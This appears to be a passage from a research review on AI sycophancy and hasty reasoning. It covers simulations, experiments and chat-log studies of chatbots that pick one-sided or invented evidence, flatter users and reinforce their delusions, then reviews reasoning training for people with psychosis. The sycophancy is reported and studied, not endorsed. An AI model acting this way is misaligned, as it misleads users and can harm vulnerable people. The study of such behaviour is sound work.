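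The researchers ran 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds at each of eleven values of π, and counted how often the user became at least 99% sure of the false claim. With an impartial assistant, this almost never happened. With an assistant that always supported her and could invent evidence, it happened in half of the conversations. Even at π = 0.1, the rate was significantly higher than with the impartial assistant. The simulated user reasons without error but believes that the assistant is impartial.

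To stop the assistant from inventing things, Chandra and colleagues restricted it to true evidence. The rate fell but still rose with π. The bead example, which uses the same numbers, helps show why. If the user wrongly favours pink and keeps saying so, an assistant that always selects beads to match her opinion will show her pink 64% of the time and green 36%. She takes each bead at face value, so pink's lead in her count grows by an average of 0.28 a round. She needs a lead of twelve to be 99% sure, which takes about 43 rounds. When the assistant selects in only some of its replies, pink still outnumbers green on average as long as that share is above about 42%. Below that level, the evidence favours the truth on average, and only an unlucky run misleads her.

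Chandra and colleagues give an order-of-magnitude estimate of 50% to 70% for π in leading models. The estimate comes from tests of how models respond to users' opinions on medical and mathematical questions, so it may not match how often models select facts in ordinary conversation.

A second set of simulations tested another remedy, warning the user. The simulated user knew that the assistant might be sycophantic and exactly how a sycophantic assistant chooses its evidence, and she estimated π as she went along. This helped a great deal, especially against the most sycophantic assistants, because she soon noticed that they always agreed. But when π was between 0.1 and 0.5, spirals were still more common than with an impartial assistant. A warned user did slightly worse when the assistant could present only true evidence than when it could invent evidence, probably because selective use of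 true facts is harder to detect.

The paper's title makes this sound worse than it is for the warned user. If her beliefs about the assistant's habits are accurate and she starts at even odds, probability theory limits her chance of ever becoming 99% sure of the false claim to 1 in 99, averaged over the values of π she considers possible. The very high rates occur when the user believes the assistant is impartial. Chandra and colleagues accept that the remaining increases are sometimes small, but reply that a small fraction of a billion users is still many people.

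Real users are also unlikely to do the calculation. Chandra and colleagues mention two men from press reports: Eugene Torres, who came to believe he was living in a false universe, and Allan Brooks, who believed he had made a fundamental mathematical discovery. Both kept believing after they began to suspect that their chatbot was flattering them. Still, the simulated user is worse off in one respect, because she can never ask anybody else. A real user could get the independent evidence that the simulation leaves out from a single conversation with a doctor about vaccines.

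### Experiments on certainty and on liking agreement

People become surer of real opinions after talking to an agreeable assistant. Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, ran three experiments with 3,285 people, four political topics and four language models. The topics included gun rights and abortion, according to Tech Policy Press' *What Research Says About AI Sycophancy*. It also reports that participants rated their support for gun control and their certainty before the researchers randomly assigned them to a condition. Brief conversations with sycophantic chatbots made people's views more extreme and made them more certain, while chatbots that challenged them had the opposite effect.

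Sycophantic replies usually combine one-sided facts with validation, and these experiments also separate their effects. The one-sided facts drove the change in certainty and extremity, while validation made the conversation more enjoyable. This fits the bead example, where the harm comes entirely from which beads the assistant shows. It also suggests that an assistant could be friendly about a user's feelings while giving her a fair sample of the facts, and that she might enjoy the conversation almost as much.

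People are bad at judging which assistant gives them a fair sample of the evidence. Participants saw the sycophantic chatbots as unbiased and the disagreeable ones as highly biased, and they consistently chose the sycophantic ones. A disagreeable chatbot may well be biased, because it also selects facts, but against the user's view. Lower certainty after talking to a disagreeable chatbot is no better justified than higher certainty after talking to a sycophantic one. These results don't show how certain a person should be about gun control, because no experimenter can grade answers to that question as right or wrong.

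Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied something closer to the woman's situation. They found that 11 leading models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did, even when the users described deceiving others or breaking the law. In three experiments with 2,405 participants, some of whom discussed conflicts from their own lives, a single conversation with a sycophantic model left people more convinced that they were in the right and less willing to take responsibility or repair the relationship. The technology news site The Decoder reports that willingness to apologise or resolve the conflict fell by up to 28%.

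A possible reason is that the assistant's replies leave out the other person. An earlier version of the paper, *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), found in an exploratory analysis that the sycophantic model's replies mentioned the other person and considered that person's point of view less often than a non-sycophantic model's replies did. A woman who has just described a silent friend would then read a lot about her own hurt and little about what the friend's day might have been like. She would not get the other explanations she needs to see that the silence is weak evidence.

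Participants nevertheless rated the sycophantic model's replies as better, trusted it more and were more likely to want to use it again. According to The Decoder, the effect on their judgement was the same when the tone was neutral and machine-like instead of gushing, and when participants were told that the reply came from an AI. That agrees with what Rathje and colleagues found about one-sided facts, though both teams measured what people believed afterwards, not whether they looked for more evidence.

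### What long conversations look like

Experiments of this kind last minutes, whereas the users in newspaper stories about "AI psychosis" talked to chatbots for weeks or months. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) examines the complete logs of 19 people who reported psychological harm, many of them found through a support group. The logs contain 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations. About half of these users developed pseudoscientific theories, such as one about travelling faster than light, and about half discussed whether the AI was sentient.

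The researchers wrote 28 descriptions of message types and had a language model label every message. They found signs of sycophancy in most of the chatbots' messages (the paper gives both "more than 70%" and "more than 80%"). In 37.5% of chatbot messages, the chatbot attributed grand significance to the user or the user's ideas. The overall sycophancy figure needs some caution because it includes messages that merely summarise what the user has just said, which made up 36.3% of the total. Summarising is part of good listening, but it becomes a problem when the summary states the user's guess more confidently than the user did, as often happened here.

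After either the user or the chatbot expressed romantic interest, the rest of the conversation was on average more than twice as long as after other messages at a similar point. It was more than 50% longer after the chatbot presented itself as sentient. Moore and colleagues point out that these topics could prolong conversations or simply come up with people who are already deeply involved. Either way, length is a poor indicator of careful thinking in these logs, because users exchanged thousands of messages but nearly all of what they received had come through the chatbot.

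*The Dynamics of Delusion* (Mehta, Moore and colleagues, 2026) used logs from 19 such users to examine whether chatbots merely echo the delusions people bring to them or whether each side reinforces the other. The researchers labelled each message as endorsing a delusion or not, then fitted a model in which every earlier endorsement raises the odds of a later one by an amount that fades with each turn. They estimated this effect separately for the user's influence on the chatbot, the chatbot's influence on the user, and each side's influence on its own later messages.

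Removing the chatbot's influence on the user made the statistical model fit significantly worse, which supports the idea that the user and chatbot reinforce each other's delusions. A user's delusional message had a strong immediate effect on the chatbot, but that effect halved within half a turn. The chatbot's effect on the user was weaker at first but lasted nearly twice as long. The largest accumulated influence was that of the chatbot's earlier messages on its later ones. On average, this roughly tripled the odds that the chatbot's next message would endorse a delusion, while the chatbot's influence on the user raised the odds that the user's next message would do so by about half.

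If that is right, agreement with the user is only part of the problem. Once a chatbot has endorsed an idea, it tends to keep endorsing it to stay consistent, and the user may count each repetition as new support. These repetitions should count as a single report, as with the acquaintances who all repeat one person's impression.

The logs cannot prove that the chatbots caused anything. Mehta and colleagues describe their result as dependence over time, because testing for causation would mean deliberately inducing delusions, which would be unethical. A shared topic could produce much of the pattern, since a long discussion of a cosmic revelation will yield delusional messages from both sides whoever is leading. The labelling may also contribute, because the language model that labelled each message saw the three before it, so a strange earlier message could have affected the next one's label.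 All the users had reported harm, and most of those whose model was known had used GPT-4o, released in 2024. Nobody has compared their logs with those of people who had equally long conversations without harm.

### When the first answer ends the search

Even an assistant with no tendency to agree with users can lead them to settle on a belief sooner. Search results list several sources, which may disagree, and the reader has to open some of them and put together an answer. An assistant gives an answer immediately. This saves time when the answer is right, but a user who gets a wrong answer may never see the page that contradicts it.

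In *Effects of LLM-based Search on Decision Making*, Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 90 participants to use either a conventional search engine or a tool that ran on GPT-3.5 and answered questions directly. Participants imagined running a delivery service and made five choices between pairs of cars, looking for the one with more cargo space relative to its length. The first four choices involved popular cars for which the model usually gave correct information. The last involved a Toyota whose cargo space the model tended to report with the seats up instead of down.

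| | Web search | AI tool |
|---|---|---|
| Average time per choice | 3.4 minutes | 1.6 minutes |
| Average number of queries | 2.5 | 1.9 |
| Correct, first four choices | 92% | 95% |
| Correct, last choice | 93% | 47% |
| Rating of the experience, out of 5 | 3.1 | 4.4 |

On the first four choices, people with the AI tool took half the time and were no less accurate, and their small lead in accuracy could be chance. On the last choice, they did no better than a coin toss. Of the 51 people with the tool, 30 asked only one question, and 23 of those accepted a wrong answer. Ten asked two questions, and four of them went wrong. The 11 who asked four or more all chose correctly. They had asked about parts of the problem, such as the length of one car, and the model got those parts right. Nobody who received a wrong answer asked again. People with the tool rated its results as reliable as the other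 group rated the search engine's, so they seem not to have noticed the errors.

People who asked only one question were not necessarily hasty, because a further check has to be worth the trouble. Web search took 1.8 minutes longer and raised accuracy by 46 percentage points on the difficult choice. If one choice in five is difficult, as in the experiment, and the two methods do equally well on the others, web search lowers the error rate by an average of 9 percentage points. The extra time is worthwhile when avoiding a wrong choice is worth more than about 20 minutes of the user's time, which is surely true of buying a van. If only one choice in fifty is difficult, this threshold rises to more than three hours, and taking the first answer is sensible for most small questions.

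Models have improved a great deal since spring 2023, when Spatharioti and colleagues ran this experiment, so difficult cases are rarer. Accepting the quick answer therefore works out better on average, but users also get less practice in noticing errors and have less reason to look for them. The value of accepting it also depends on whether the user can tell which answers are doubtful. In a second experiment with 120 people, the researchers highlighted in red the numbers to which the model had given a low probability. Accuracy on the difficult choice was 26% without highlighting, 53% with red highlighting alone and 58% when the tool also marked high-probability numbers in green. Most people who saw highlighting asked a second question, while most of those without it did not. The researchers gave the tool the correct measurements from the second query on, so asking again was more useful here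 than it would often be elsewhere.

Other studies have also found that assistants save people effort without worsening their results when the answers are sound. *The Decision to Verify* (Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne, 2026) reviews several of these. In one, people had to find the best option from a set, and those using ChatGPT opened fewer websites than those using Google and performed as well. In another, people did 24 tasks with both Bing Chat and Bing Search. They performed equally well with each, but put in less effort and felt more successful with Bing Chat. In a third, people checked factual claims. Those using a chatbot were faster than those reading Wikipedia passages and about as accurate overall, but did worse when the chatbot's explanation was wrong. In a study of medical questions, however, people with an AI answer consulted other sources less often and were less accurate than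 people without one.

Searching the web can produce unwarranted confidence too. Mayerhofer, Capra and Elsweiler (2025), in *Blending Queries and Conversations*, gave 22 people four yes-or-no questions about medical treatments and let them use web search, a GPT-3.5 chatbot or both. Confidence rose on every question, but the share of correct answers rose on only two, to 95% and 100%, and fell on the other two. Before searching, 59% correctly said that traction does not help low back pain, with an average confidence of 2.1 out of 7. Afterwards, 14% said so, and average confidence was 5.5. Almost three quarters of the participants had used both the search engine and the chatbot for that question, and only 5% had used the chatbot alone. Because the sample is tiny and people chose their own tools, it is unclear which tool was responsible, but the results do show that using both does not guarantee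 a correct answer.

The form of an answer can also discourage further questions. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, showed 308 people answers from a fictional model, with or without an explanation and with or without links to sources. Both additions made people more confident and less likely to ask a follow-up question. Explanations increased reliance on right and wrong answers alike. Links increased reliance on right answers, though less than explanations did, and reduced reliance on wrong ones. Explanations that contradicted themselves also made people less likely to accept a wrong answer. Someone who asks fewer questions because she has a source to inspect is therefore better off than someone who does so because the explanation sounded complete.

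### Who checks an answer

Outside the laboratory, people can use a search engine alongside the assistant, so perhaps they check the answers that need it. Yazan and colleagues tested this with 199 people who answered six multiple-choice factual questions, such as which South American country has the most plant species after Brazil. Each question came with an answer from a chatbot that ran on GPT-4.1, and three of the six answers were wrong. Participants could click a button to search Google for the question or use any other source, and a browser extension recorded the pages they visited. The researchers wrote five of the six questions themselves because newer models could answer most of the questions that chatbots had failed in the past.

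Checking was a habit. Eighty-two people opened at least one ordinary web page for every one of the six questions, while 63 never opened any. In the study's statistical model, people were no more likely to open a page when the chatbot was wrong than when it was right. They opened pages more often when they thought the question was difficult for a chatbot, and much less often if they trusted chatbots in general. Some people therefore spent effort checking answers that were already correct, and others accepted errors that a search might have exposed. Neither group followed a good stopping rule, which would base the decision to continue on what they had seen so far.

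These figures probably overstate how much people check in daily life. Participants had just installed a tracker, every question had a search button beside it, and the researchers excluded anyone who agreed with the chatbot every time and finished within five minutes. That exclusion is a reasonable way to screen out people who were not trying, but it could also remove some who trust chatbots completely.

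Half the participants used a chatbot that wrote with emojis, called each question amazing and offered to explore the topic further. It gave the same facts as the neutral chatbot. When the chatbot was wrong, people agreed with the warm version more often, although they were not significantly less likely to choose the correct answer. This is slightly inconsistent with The Decoder's report that tone made no difference in the experiments on personal conflicts. The statistical evidence for an effect of warmth is modest (p = 0.03, in one of several analyses), so selected content remains the better-supported cause of unwarranted confidence.

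Opening more web pages did not make people more accurate, largely because the researchers had made the chatbot's error on each question the most common misleading answer in the search results. Someone who checked was therefore likely to find a page with the same mistake, which would have seemed like a second source but added almost no evidence. People who consulted another AI tool were more accurate overall, but the advantage was clear only when the first chatbot had been right. When it had been wrong, asking another AI made no significant difference.

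## What happens when people are trained to slow down

Checking is partly a habit, and since 2007 psychologists have been trying to improve that habit in people with psychosis. Their best-studied method is metacognitive training, which uses group or individual sessions to teach people to notice hasty and overconfident thinking. Trials of this training provide evidence on whether practice can change how much evidence people gather, and whether that change is what helps them.

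### A session on jumping to conclusions

The standard course has eight or ten modules, and more than one deals with jumping to conclusions. A trainer works through slides with the group, and newcomers can join at any point because no module depends on an earlier one. The session opens with an explanation of the bias and some everyday examples of quick decisions that go wrong, and then the group does exercises.

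In the picture-completion exercise, the trainer shows a drawing with most of its lines missing and a list of things it might show. More lines appear at each stage, and participants say how likely each option seems, whether they are ready to decide, and why. Suppose the options are a lemon, a mouse, a frog and a ladder, and the first line is a curve that fits the lemon, mouse and frog equally well but not the ladder. Each of those three then warrants 33% confidence, so anyone who decides now will be wrong two times out of three. If the next lines are four times as likely in a drawing of a frog as in one of a lemon or a mouse, the warranted confidence in the frog rises to 67%. Once the drawing is complete, everyone can see who decided too early and which lines were worth waiting for.

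The trainer then invites participants to talk about situations they have misread in their own lives, and hands out exercises to do at home.

The training deliberately starts with neutral material, such as a drawing of a frog, rather than a patient's belief that the neighbours are spying. The patient has probably had to defend that belief many times, but is unlikely to mind much about being wrong about a frog. Patients can also see their mistake when the drawing is finished, so the trainer doesn't have to correct them. Penney, Sauvé and colleagues (2022), in *Immediate and Sustained Outcomes and Moderators Associated With Metacognitive Training for Psychosis*, describe this as a less confrontational way to begin, which should help patient and therapist build a relationship before they work on the symptoms directly. According to Goncalves, Lamarca and colleagues (2026), in *Examining sex as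 a potential moderator of metacognitive training for psychosis efficacy*, the neutral tasks also suit people who have little motivation or little insight into their illness.

However, the lesson may not carry over to anything that matters to the patient. Someone who is suspicious of the neighbours will never be shown everything they are doing. For this reason, Garety, Waller and colleagues (2014), in *Cognitive Mechanisms of Change in Delusions*, kept the picture exercise but added four tasks of their own. Three of the programme's five tasks used material meant to trigger paranoid thoughts, so that patients would practise the skill while feeling suspicious, which is when they would need it.

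### Delusions improve more than the biases do

Penney and colleagues reviewed 43 studies of metacognitive training, 30 of them randomised, and pooled results from 1,816 participants. Delusions improved by g = 0.69 (95% confidence interval 0.45 to 0.93), but cognitive biases, which the training targets, improved by only g = 0.16 (0.03 to 0.29). If each effect were a simple difference between a trained and an untrained group, a randomly chosen trained patient would have milder delusions than a randomly chosen untrained patient about 69% of the time, and less bias about 55% of the time. The symptom benefits were still present a year later.

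Even 0.16 may be too high. When the reviewers kept only the randomised trials, the effect on biases was only a trend, and the pattern of results suggested that some studies with disappointing results had gone unpublished. Penney and colleagues suspect that the beads and fish tasks measure biases poorly, and argue that a small reduction in bias could still matter to patients. The training may also help in some way that has little to do with jumping to conclusions, whose link with delusions is disputed.

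An earlier meta-analysis by Van Oosterhout, Smit and colleagues (2016), *Metacognitive training for schizophrenia spectrum patients*, found no reliable benefit. It estimated an effect of 0.22 on delusions from seven studies and 0.31 on data gathering from three, but neither was statistically significant. Correcting for unpublished studies reduced the effect on delusions to 0.03. The researchers rated the methods of most of the studies as poor.

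The training's developers replied in a letter accusing van Oosterhout and colleagues of a "study-gathering bias", saying they had applied their criteria inconsistently and left out eligible trials. The reviewers responded with a re-analysis that covered more studies, asking in its title whether meta-analyses should favour quality or quantity. Some of the disagreement is due to timing, because Penney and colleagues could include many later trials and attribute their larger effects mainly to newer, better ones. The two sides disagree much less about data gathering. The sceptics' estimate for data gathering was higher than the later figure for biases in general, but with 219 participants it was too imprecise to rule out zero.

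Meinhart, Sauvé and colleagues (2025), in *Metacognitive training for psychosis (MCT)*, assessed the meta-analyses of this training. Seven of the eight they could analyse favoured it on at least one outcome. However, they rated the methodological quality of every meta-analysis as low or critically low, and graded all the significant evidence as weak, partly because their scheme requires more than 1,000 trained participants for any higher grade. The meta-analyses also drew on many of the same trials, so the seven favourable results are far from independent. The trials varied so much that a new one could plausibly find anything from a moderate worsening of delusions (g = −0.50) to a very large improvement (g = 1.78).

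One of the developers, Steffen Moritz, is a co-author of the reviews by Penney and by Meinhart and of both 2026 analyses of pooled patient data described below. The materials are free, but researchers may still favour a treatment they invented. Penney and colleagues let Moritz check that their search was complete but kept him out of study selection, data extraction and analysis. Goncalves and colleagues took similar precautions and acknowledge that these cannot fully rule out this bias. The sceptics had prior involvement too, since van Oosterhout had led a randomised trial of the group training that found no benefit for delusions or reasoning.

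### What the pooled patient data add

Goncalves, Lamarca and colleagues obtained individual records for 633 trained patients from 22 studies, rather than combining each study's averages as meta-analyses usually do. Among those tested, 55.3% were extreme responders before training and 51.4% afterwards. Patients also became slightly less certain of their own judgements, but no more inclined to question them.

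The published odds ratio for extreme responding, 0.59, makes the effect seem much larger than a fall of four percentage points does. The raw percentages give an odds ratio of about 0.85. The published figure comes from a statistical model that estimates the change in odds for a given individual, which is larger than the change for the whole group when people differ greatly in how hasty they are initially. The two percentages also come from somewhat different groups, because 394 patients had a result before training and only 321 had one afterwards.

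A more serious problem is that this analysis has no control group, because the control treatments in the original studies were too varied to merge. Patients who receive no training also become less hasty when they repeat the test. In a trial of a therapy called SlowMo, extreme responding on the 85:15 task fell from 46% to 37% over 24 weeks among patients receiving only usual care. In the 2014 experiment by Garety, Waller and colleagues, it fell from 40% to 31% among controls who did unrelated computer tasks. The four-point fall with training is smaller than these nine-point falls without it, so it is no evidence that the training worked.

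In *Baseline cognitive insight moderates the efficacy of metacognitive training for psychosis*, Goncalves, Ochoa and colleagues (2026) compared 355 trained patients with 259 control patients. They looked at cognitive insight, which is how far people recognise that their beliefs and interpretations could be wrong. A 15-item questionnaire measures it with separate scores for willingness to question oneself and for certainty.

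| Patients' position before training | Willingness to question oneself: effect of training (d) | Certainty: effect of training (d) |
|---|---|---|
| Third with the least insight on that score | 0.51 | −0.52 |
| Middle third | −0.14 | significant reduction |
| Third with the most insight on that score | −0.06 | −0.03 |

The people with the least insight gained the most, and those who already had a good deal gained almost nothing. Low scores tend to rise on retesting with or without training, but that should affect the control group equally. More than a quarter of the patients started with high insight, which may help explain why earlier trials found inconsistent effects.

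This is encouraging for anyone hoping to reach people who feel sure they are right. But patients rated themselves, and those taught to value self-doubt also learn how to answer a questionnaire about it. The differences were modest in absolute terms. The analysis did not include the beads task, so it cannot show whether the people who gained insight also gathered more evidence.

### SlowMo

SlowMo is a therapy for paranoia that combines sessions with a psychologist and an app. It is based on a theory, set out in the research review *Fast and slow thinking in distressing delusions*, that people quickly interpret a strange or ambiguous event, then accept the interpretation without considering alternatives. In eight sessions of 60 to 90 minutes, patients learn to notice this fast thinking and to slow down for a moment. A touchscreen laptop shows them animated stories and games, and displays their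 worries as thought bubbles. A phone app then gives them the same strategies and their own "safer" thoughts to use in daily life.

In *Effects of SlowMo, a Blended Digital Therapy Targeting Reasoning, on Paranoia* (2021), Garety, Ward and colleagues randomly assigned 361 people with psychosis and long-lasting, distressing paranoia to SlowMo plus usual care or to usual care alone. The main outcome was the score on a paranoia questionnaire, which ranges from 32 to 160, at 24 weeks. Scores fell from 105 to 82 with SlowMo and from 106 to 86 without it. The adjusted difference of 5.3 points was not statistically significant (d = 0.20, p = 0.06). At 12 weeks, just after therapy ended, the difference was 8.1 points and statistically significant (d = 0.30).

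The other measures of paranoia were more favourable. Interviewers who were not supposed to know which treatment a patient had received rated delusions as milder in the SlowMo group at 24 weeks (d = 0.50). SlowMo probably helps somewhat, but the comparison group had no extra sessions, so some of the benefit could come from spending hours with an attentive psychologist.

The trial also measured several kinds of reasoning, which makes it possible to see what had changed after 24 weeks.

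| Measure | SlowMo, start to 24 weeks | Usual care, start to 24 weeks | Significant difference? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rated possibility of being mistaken (0–100%) | 35 to 45 | 35 to 38 | Yes |
| Could give another explanation | 44% to 54% | 48% to 52% | No |
| Beads drawn, 85:15 | 3.8 to 5.2 | 3.9 to 4.1 | Yes |
| Beads drawn, 60:40 | 5.7 to 7.0 | 5.7 to 6.5 | No |
| Extreme responding, 85:15 | 57% to 34% | 46% to 37% | No |
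| Extreme responding, 60:40 | 40% to 27% | 33% to 26% | No |
| Worry score | 56.9 to 52.2 | 56.6 to 54.5 | Yes |

Data gathering barely improved relative to usual care. The large fall in extreme responding on the easy task is misleading because the SlowMo group happened to start hastier, and the groups finished only three points apart. Only one of the trial's eight comparisons on the beads tasks, counting both time points, was significant. (The article's text dates that result to 12 weeks, but the results table lists it at 24.) All eight differences favoured SlowMo, so a small effect is plausible. Garety, Ward and colleagues conclude that there was little evidence of change in jumping to conclusions, and that it may be hard to change.

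Belief flexibility improved on one of its two main measures. Patients became more willing to say they might be mistaken about their paranoid belief, but not reliably better at thinking of another explanation. Worry also fell, although the therapy did not target it.

The researchers used mediation analysis to find out which of these changes might have reduced paranoia. This method multiplies the therapy's effect on, say, worry by the strength of the link between worry and paranoia, then compares the result with the therapy's total effect on paranoia. At 12 weeks, the possibility of being mistaken and worry each accounted for about 40% of the total effect. At 24 weeks, each accounted for about 56%. Since the 24-week figures add up to more than 100%, they cannot be separate contributions. People who worry less may find it easier to admit that they could be wrong, or admitting this may help them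 worry less.

The direction of cause is also uncertain. The flexibility question is about the delusion itself, so anyone whose paranoia has eased will probably be readier to say the belief could be mistaken. Garety, Waller and colleagues argued that this was unlikely in their 2014 experiment because their training targeted reasoning, not paranoia. That argument is weaker for SlowMo, which also helps people find ways to feel safer.

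### More beads without less paranoia

The 2014 experiment tested a shorter forerunner of SlowMo on 101 people with delusions. Waller, Freeman and colleagues had first tried the programme on 13 patients in a single session of about an hour and a half (*Targeting reasoning biases in delusions*, 2011). In the 2014 experiment, the treatment group worked through the exercises with a researcher over three meetings, then practised at home for two weeks, with two phone calls to encourage them. The control group did computer tasks unrelated to reasoning biases and also received two calls.

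Immediately after the training, patients in the trained group drew 6.3 beads on the 85:15 task, up from 4.5, while the control group stayed at about 4. The trained group's paranoia improved relative to the control group's only after the two weeks of homework (by 0.36 on a standardised scale). By then, trained patients were also more likely to accept that they might be mistaken.

Drawing more beads accounted for only 0% to 6% of the improvement in paranoia in the adjusted analyses. Accepting the possibility of being mistaken accounted for about 39%, though this narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.057). The assessors knew who had received the training, which may have affected the interviews more than the bead counts. Even so, the experiment suggests that people can learn to gather more evidence in a puzzle without becoming less paranoid. Garety, Waller and colleagues caution that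 drawing more beads might still help the hastiest patients, since only about a third of the trained group were extreme responders to begin with.

### Deciding about treatment

Gathering more evidence might matter more when a person has a decision to make and the evidence is available. Turner, MacBeth and colleagues, in *The effect of reducing the ‘jumping to conclusions’ bias* (2019), studied whether patients with psychosis had the capacity to decide about their own treatment. A patient who lacks capacity can lose the right to refuse medication. Someone who settles on an answer after hearing the first fact about a drug may not take in the rest.

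Turner and colleagues worked with Moritz to condense the modules on jumping to conclusions into a single hour. They randomly assigned 37 patients to this session or to an hour-long talk about which parts of the brain do what. To measure each patient's capacity to decide about treatment, an interviewer described the patient's diagnosis and the risks and benefits of taking or not taking antipsychotic medication. The interviewer then scored how well the patient understood the information, appreciated its relevance, reasoned about the options and expressed a choice.

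The trained patients improved much more in overall capacity (d = 0.96) and in appreciation (d = 0.87). Unlike in the paranoia trials, drawing more beads accounted for a large part of the benefit. This makes sense because understanding a treatment depends directly on taking in information about it. But the same researcher delivered the session, carried out the interview and ran the beads task, so patients who had just spent an hour hearing about the dangers of quick decisions knew what the researcher would like to see. Turner and colleagues call the results preliminary for this reason.

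An even smaller follow-up removed that problem. *Accelerating the development of a psychological intervention to restore treatment decision-making capacity* (Hutton, Taylor and colleagues, 2025) extended the training to six sessions and used assessors who did not know which patients had received it. The control group spent a similar amount of time with the same therapists, who listened and assessed but did not teach. All 23 patients lacked capacity at the start and were extreme responders. Nine in each group completed the assessment after treatment.

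| Aspect of capacity | Effect of training (g) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding | 0.41 | −0.55 to 1.38 |
| Reasoning | 0.79 | −0.20 to 1.79 |
| Appreciation | 1.76 | 0.62 to 2.90 |

An effect of 1.76 is very large for any psychological treatment, and estimates this large from 18 people usually shrink in bigger trials. Hutton and colleagues planned the study to test feasibility and treat all the effects as exploratory. Appreciation is also an awkward outcome for studying hasty belief formation. It partly measures whether patients accept that the diagnosis applies to them, so a higher score can mean that they have come to agree with their doctors, whether or not they weighed more evidence.

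### Which part of the training works

None of these trials isolates the effect of a single ingredient. Turner and colleagues combined the exercises that they and Moritz considered most effective, and SlowMo combines education, practice, reassurance, an app and a psychologist. The best clues come from timing, comparisons between treatments, and what changed along with the symptoms.

Penney and colleagues describe a study that tested patients after individual modules of metacognitive training. Biases fell most after the module on changing beliefs, and symptoms improved after one on understanding other people's minds. Neither module is mainly about gathering more evidence before deciding. This fits the mediation results, in which willingness to be wrong was associated with lower paranoia but the number of beads drawn was not.

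General mental exercise is another candidate. Garety, Waller and colleagues report that in a large trial by Moritz, metacognitive training did not improve patients' reasoning more than cognitive remediation, which exercises abilities such as memory and attention. Tripoli and colleagues take such comparisons as a sign that gains in data gathering come through general cognitive ability. The 2014 experiment gives this some support, because patients with better working memory gained more from the training. In *Metacognition-augmented cognitive remediation training reduces jumping to conclusions and overconfidence*, Moritz, Thoering and colleagues (2015) then combined the two approaches in a study of 90 patients recruited online. Haste and overconfidence fell but cognitive deficits did not, which suggests that people can become less hasty without improving their underlying abilities.

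Practice with personal material may also matter. In the 2014 experiment, paranoia fell only after patients had applied the exercises at home. But patients were not randomly assigned to do or skip the homework, so the improvement could simply have taken two weeks to appear.

A patient quoted in *Advances in understanding and treating persecutory delusions*, a review of research on paranoia, says of people with mobile phones that "they might be taking pictures of me, but they might not", and adds that thinking this way is less distressing. The patient has not gathered more evidence, but now has a second explanation and no longer feels certain of the first. If that is how training usually helps, "slowing down" is a slightly misleading name for it, because people still have the hasty thought but learn not to treat it as settled.

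The same review points out that standard tests of jumping to conclusions do not measure what kind of evidence a person gathers. Training people only to gather more evidence would not help someone who picks only what fits a suspicion, as the woman did when she remembered her friend's remark at dinner.

### From supervised patients to someone chatting alone

The training may help someone who asks an assistant about a silent friend less than it helped these patients, partly because she has less room to improve. The patients in the SlowMo trial had severe, persistent paranoia, and in the pooled data only people with low insight or high certainty gained much. A typical user may be more like the patients who already had good insight and gained almost nothing. But people with good insight in general can still lack it about a particular belief, so she might be thoughtful about politics but quite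 sure about her friend.

The amount of training also differs greatly. SlowMo patients who attended at least one session averaged 7.3 sessions of about 75 minutes, or roughly nine hours with a psychologist. Of the 181 people offered the therapy, 80% completed every session. In the 2014 experiment, a researcher checked that patients had understood each exercise, helped them connect it to their own experience and later phoned them at home. A user on her own can close the window as soon as the questions become annoying. Use of the SlowMo app is weak evidence of what people do without supervision, because the trial counted a patient as a user after a single interaction with the app's home screen. By that standard, 71% of the patients whose use the researchers assessed were users.

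Patients had also agreed to examine how they think. The woman typing about her friend wants to know whether the friend is angry, and she may see an exercise about frogs as an evasion. Starting with neutral material makes sense in an eight-week program but is hard to justify in an eight-minute conversation. An assistant that borrows from the training would probably have to begin with her question, which means giving up the gentle approach that the training's developers consider important.

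Some differences favour the ordinary user. She probably has better working memory than many of the patients, and in the 2014 experiment better working memory was associated with larger gains in reasoning. Her belief is a few hours old and she has not built her life around it. She can also easily check it by phoning the friend, whereas a patient who fears a secret conspiracy may have no conclusive test. Better data gathering could therefore help her more than it helped patients with paranoia, for much the same reason that it seemed to help patients who were deciding about treatment.

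The trials' measure of success does not transfer so easily to general users. The researchers counted it as an improvement when a patient's rating of the possibility of being mistaken rose from 35% to 45%, which is reasonable for people with persistent delusions. But ordinary suspicions are often correct. If the friend really is angry and the woman has good evidence for it, persuading her that she may be wrong would move her confidence further from what the evidence warrants. A trial with general users would have to record whether their beliefs were true, or at least how well the evidence supported them, and none of these trials did.

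## Experiments with assistants that question, delay or counter the user

Experiments with AI assistants fill part of this gap, because most use tasks with known answers, so researchers can check whether people end up closer to the truth. However, people can become more accurate without becoming less hasty. If an assistant correctly tells the woman that her friend has lost her phone, her belief becomes more accurate without her checking anything, and she may be just as hasty about the next unanswered message. To judge whether an assistant slows people down, we need to know whether they gathered more evidence, thought harder about the evidence they had, or just adopted the assistant's better conclusion.

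### Asking instead of telling

In *Don't Just Tell Me, Ask Me* (2023), Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues tested whether an AI system helps people more by asking than by telling. About 200 people judged whether statements were logically sound. Some had no help, some read an ordinary explanation from the system, and some read its explanation rephrased as a question. For example, if the statement were that a remedy must work because a neighbour took it and recovered, an ordinary explanation would be that one recovery doesn't show what would have happened without the remedy. The question would be whether one person's recovery shows that the remedy caused it.

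People who read questions were significantly better at recognising flawed statements than either of the other groups. The questions were partly hints, because they pointed to the weak step in the argument, but the ordinary explanations pointed to the same step and helped less. The questions also made people more likely to say they wanted to check the information against other sources.

People who want to check a statement may still not do so, and the task gave them little reason to, since they could judge a statement's logic from the statement itself. The experiment is therefore evidence that questions make people think harder about information they already have. Asking the woman whether silence usually means anger could have the same effect, but it would not give her any new information about her friend.

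Newer questioning assistants also refuse to give an answer. *Can AI-Assisted Inquiry Enhance Students' Decision-Making Skills in Socio-Scientific Issues?* (2026) describes one for lessons on climate change. It asks Socratic questions meant to make students examine their reasoning, presses them for evidence and raises counter-arguments they have missed, but it will not make the decision for them. The researchers logged how often each student checked the assistant's claims against the sources provided, which measures evidence gathering more directly than accuracy does.

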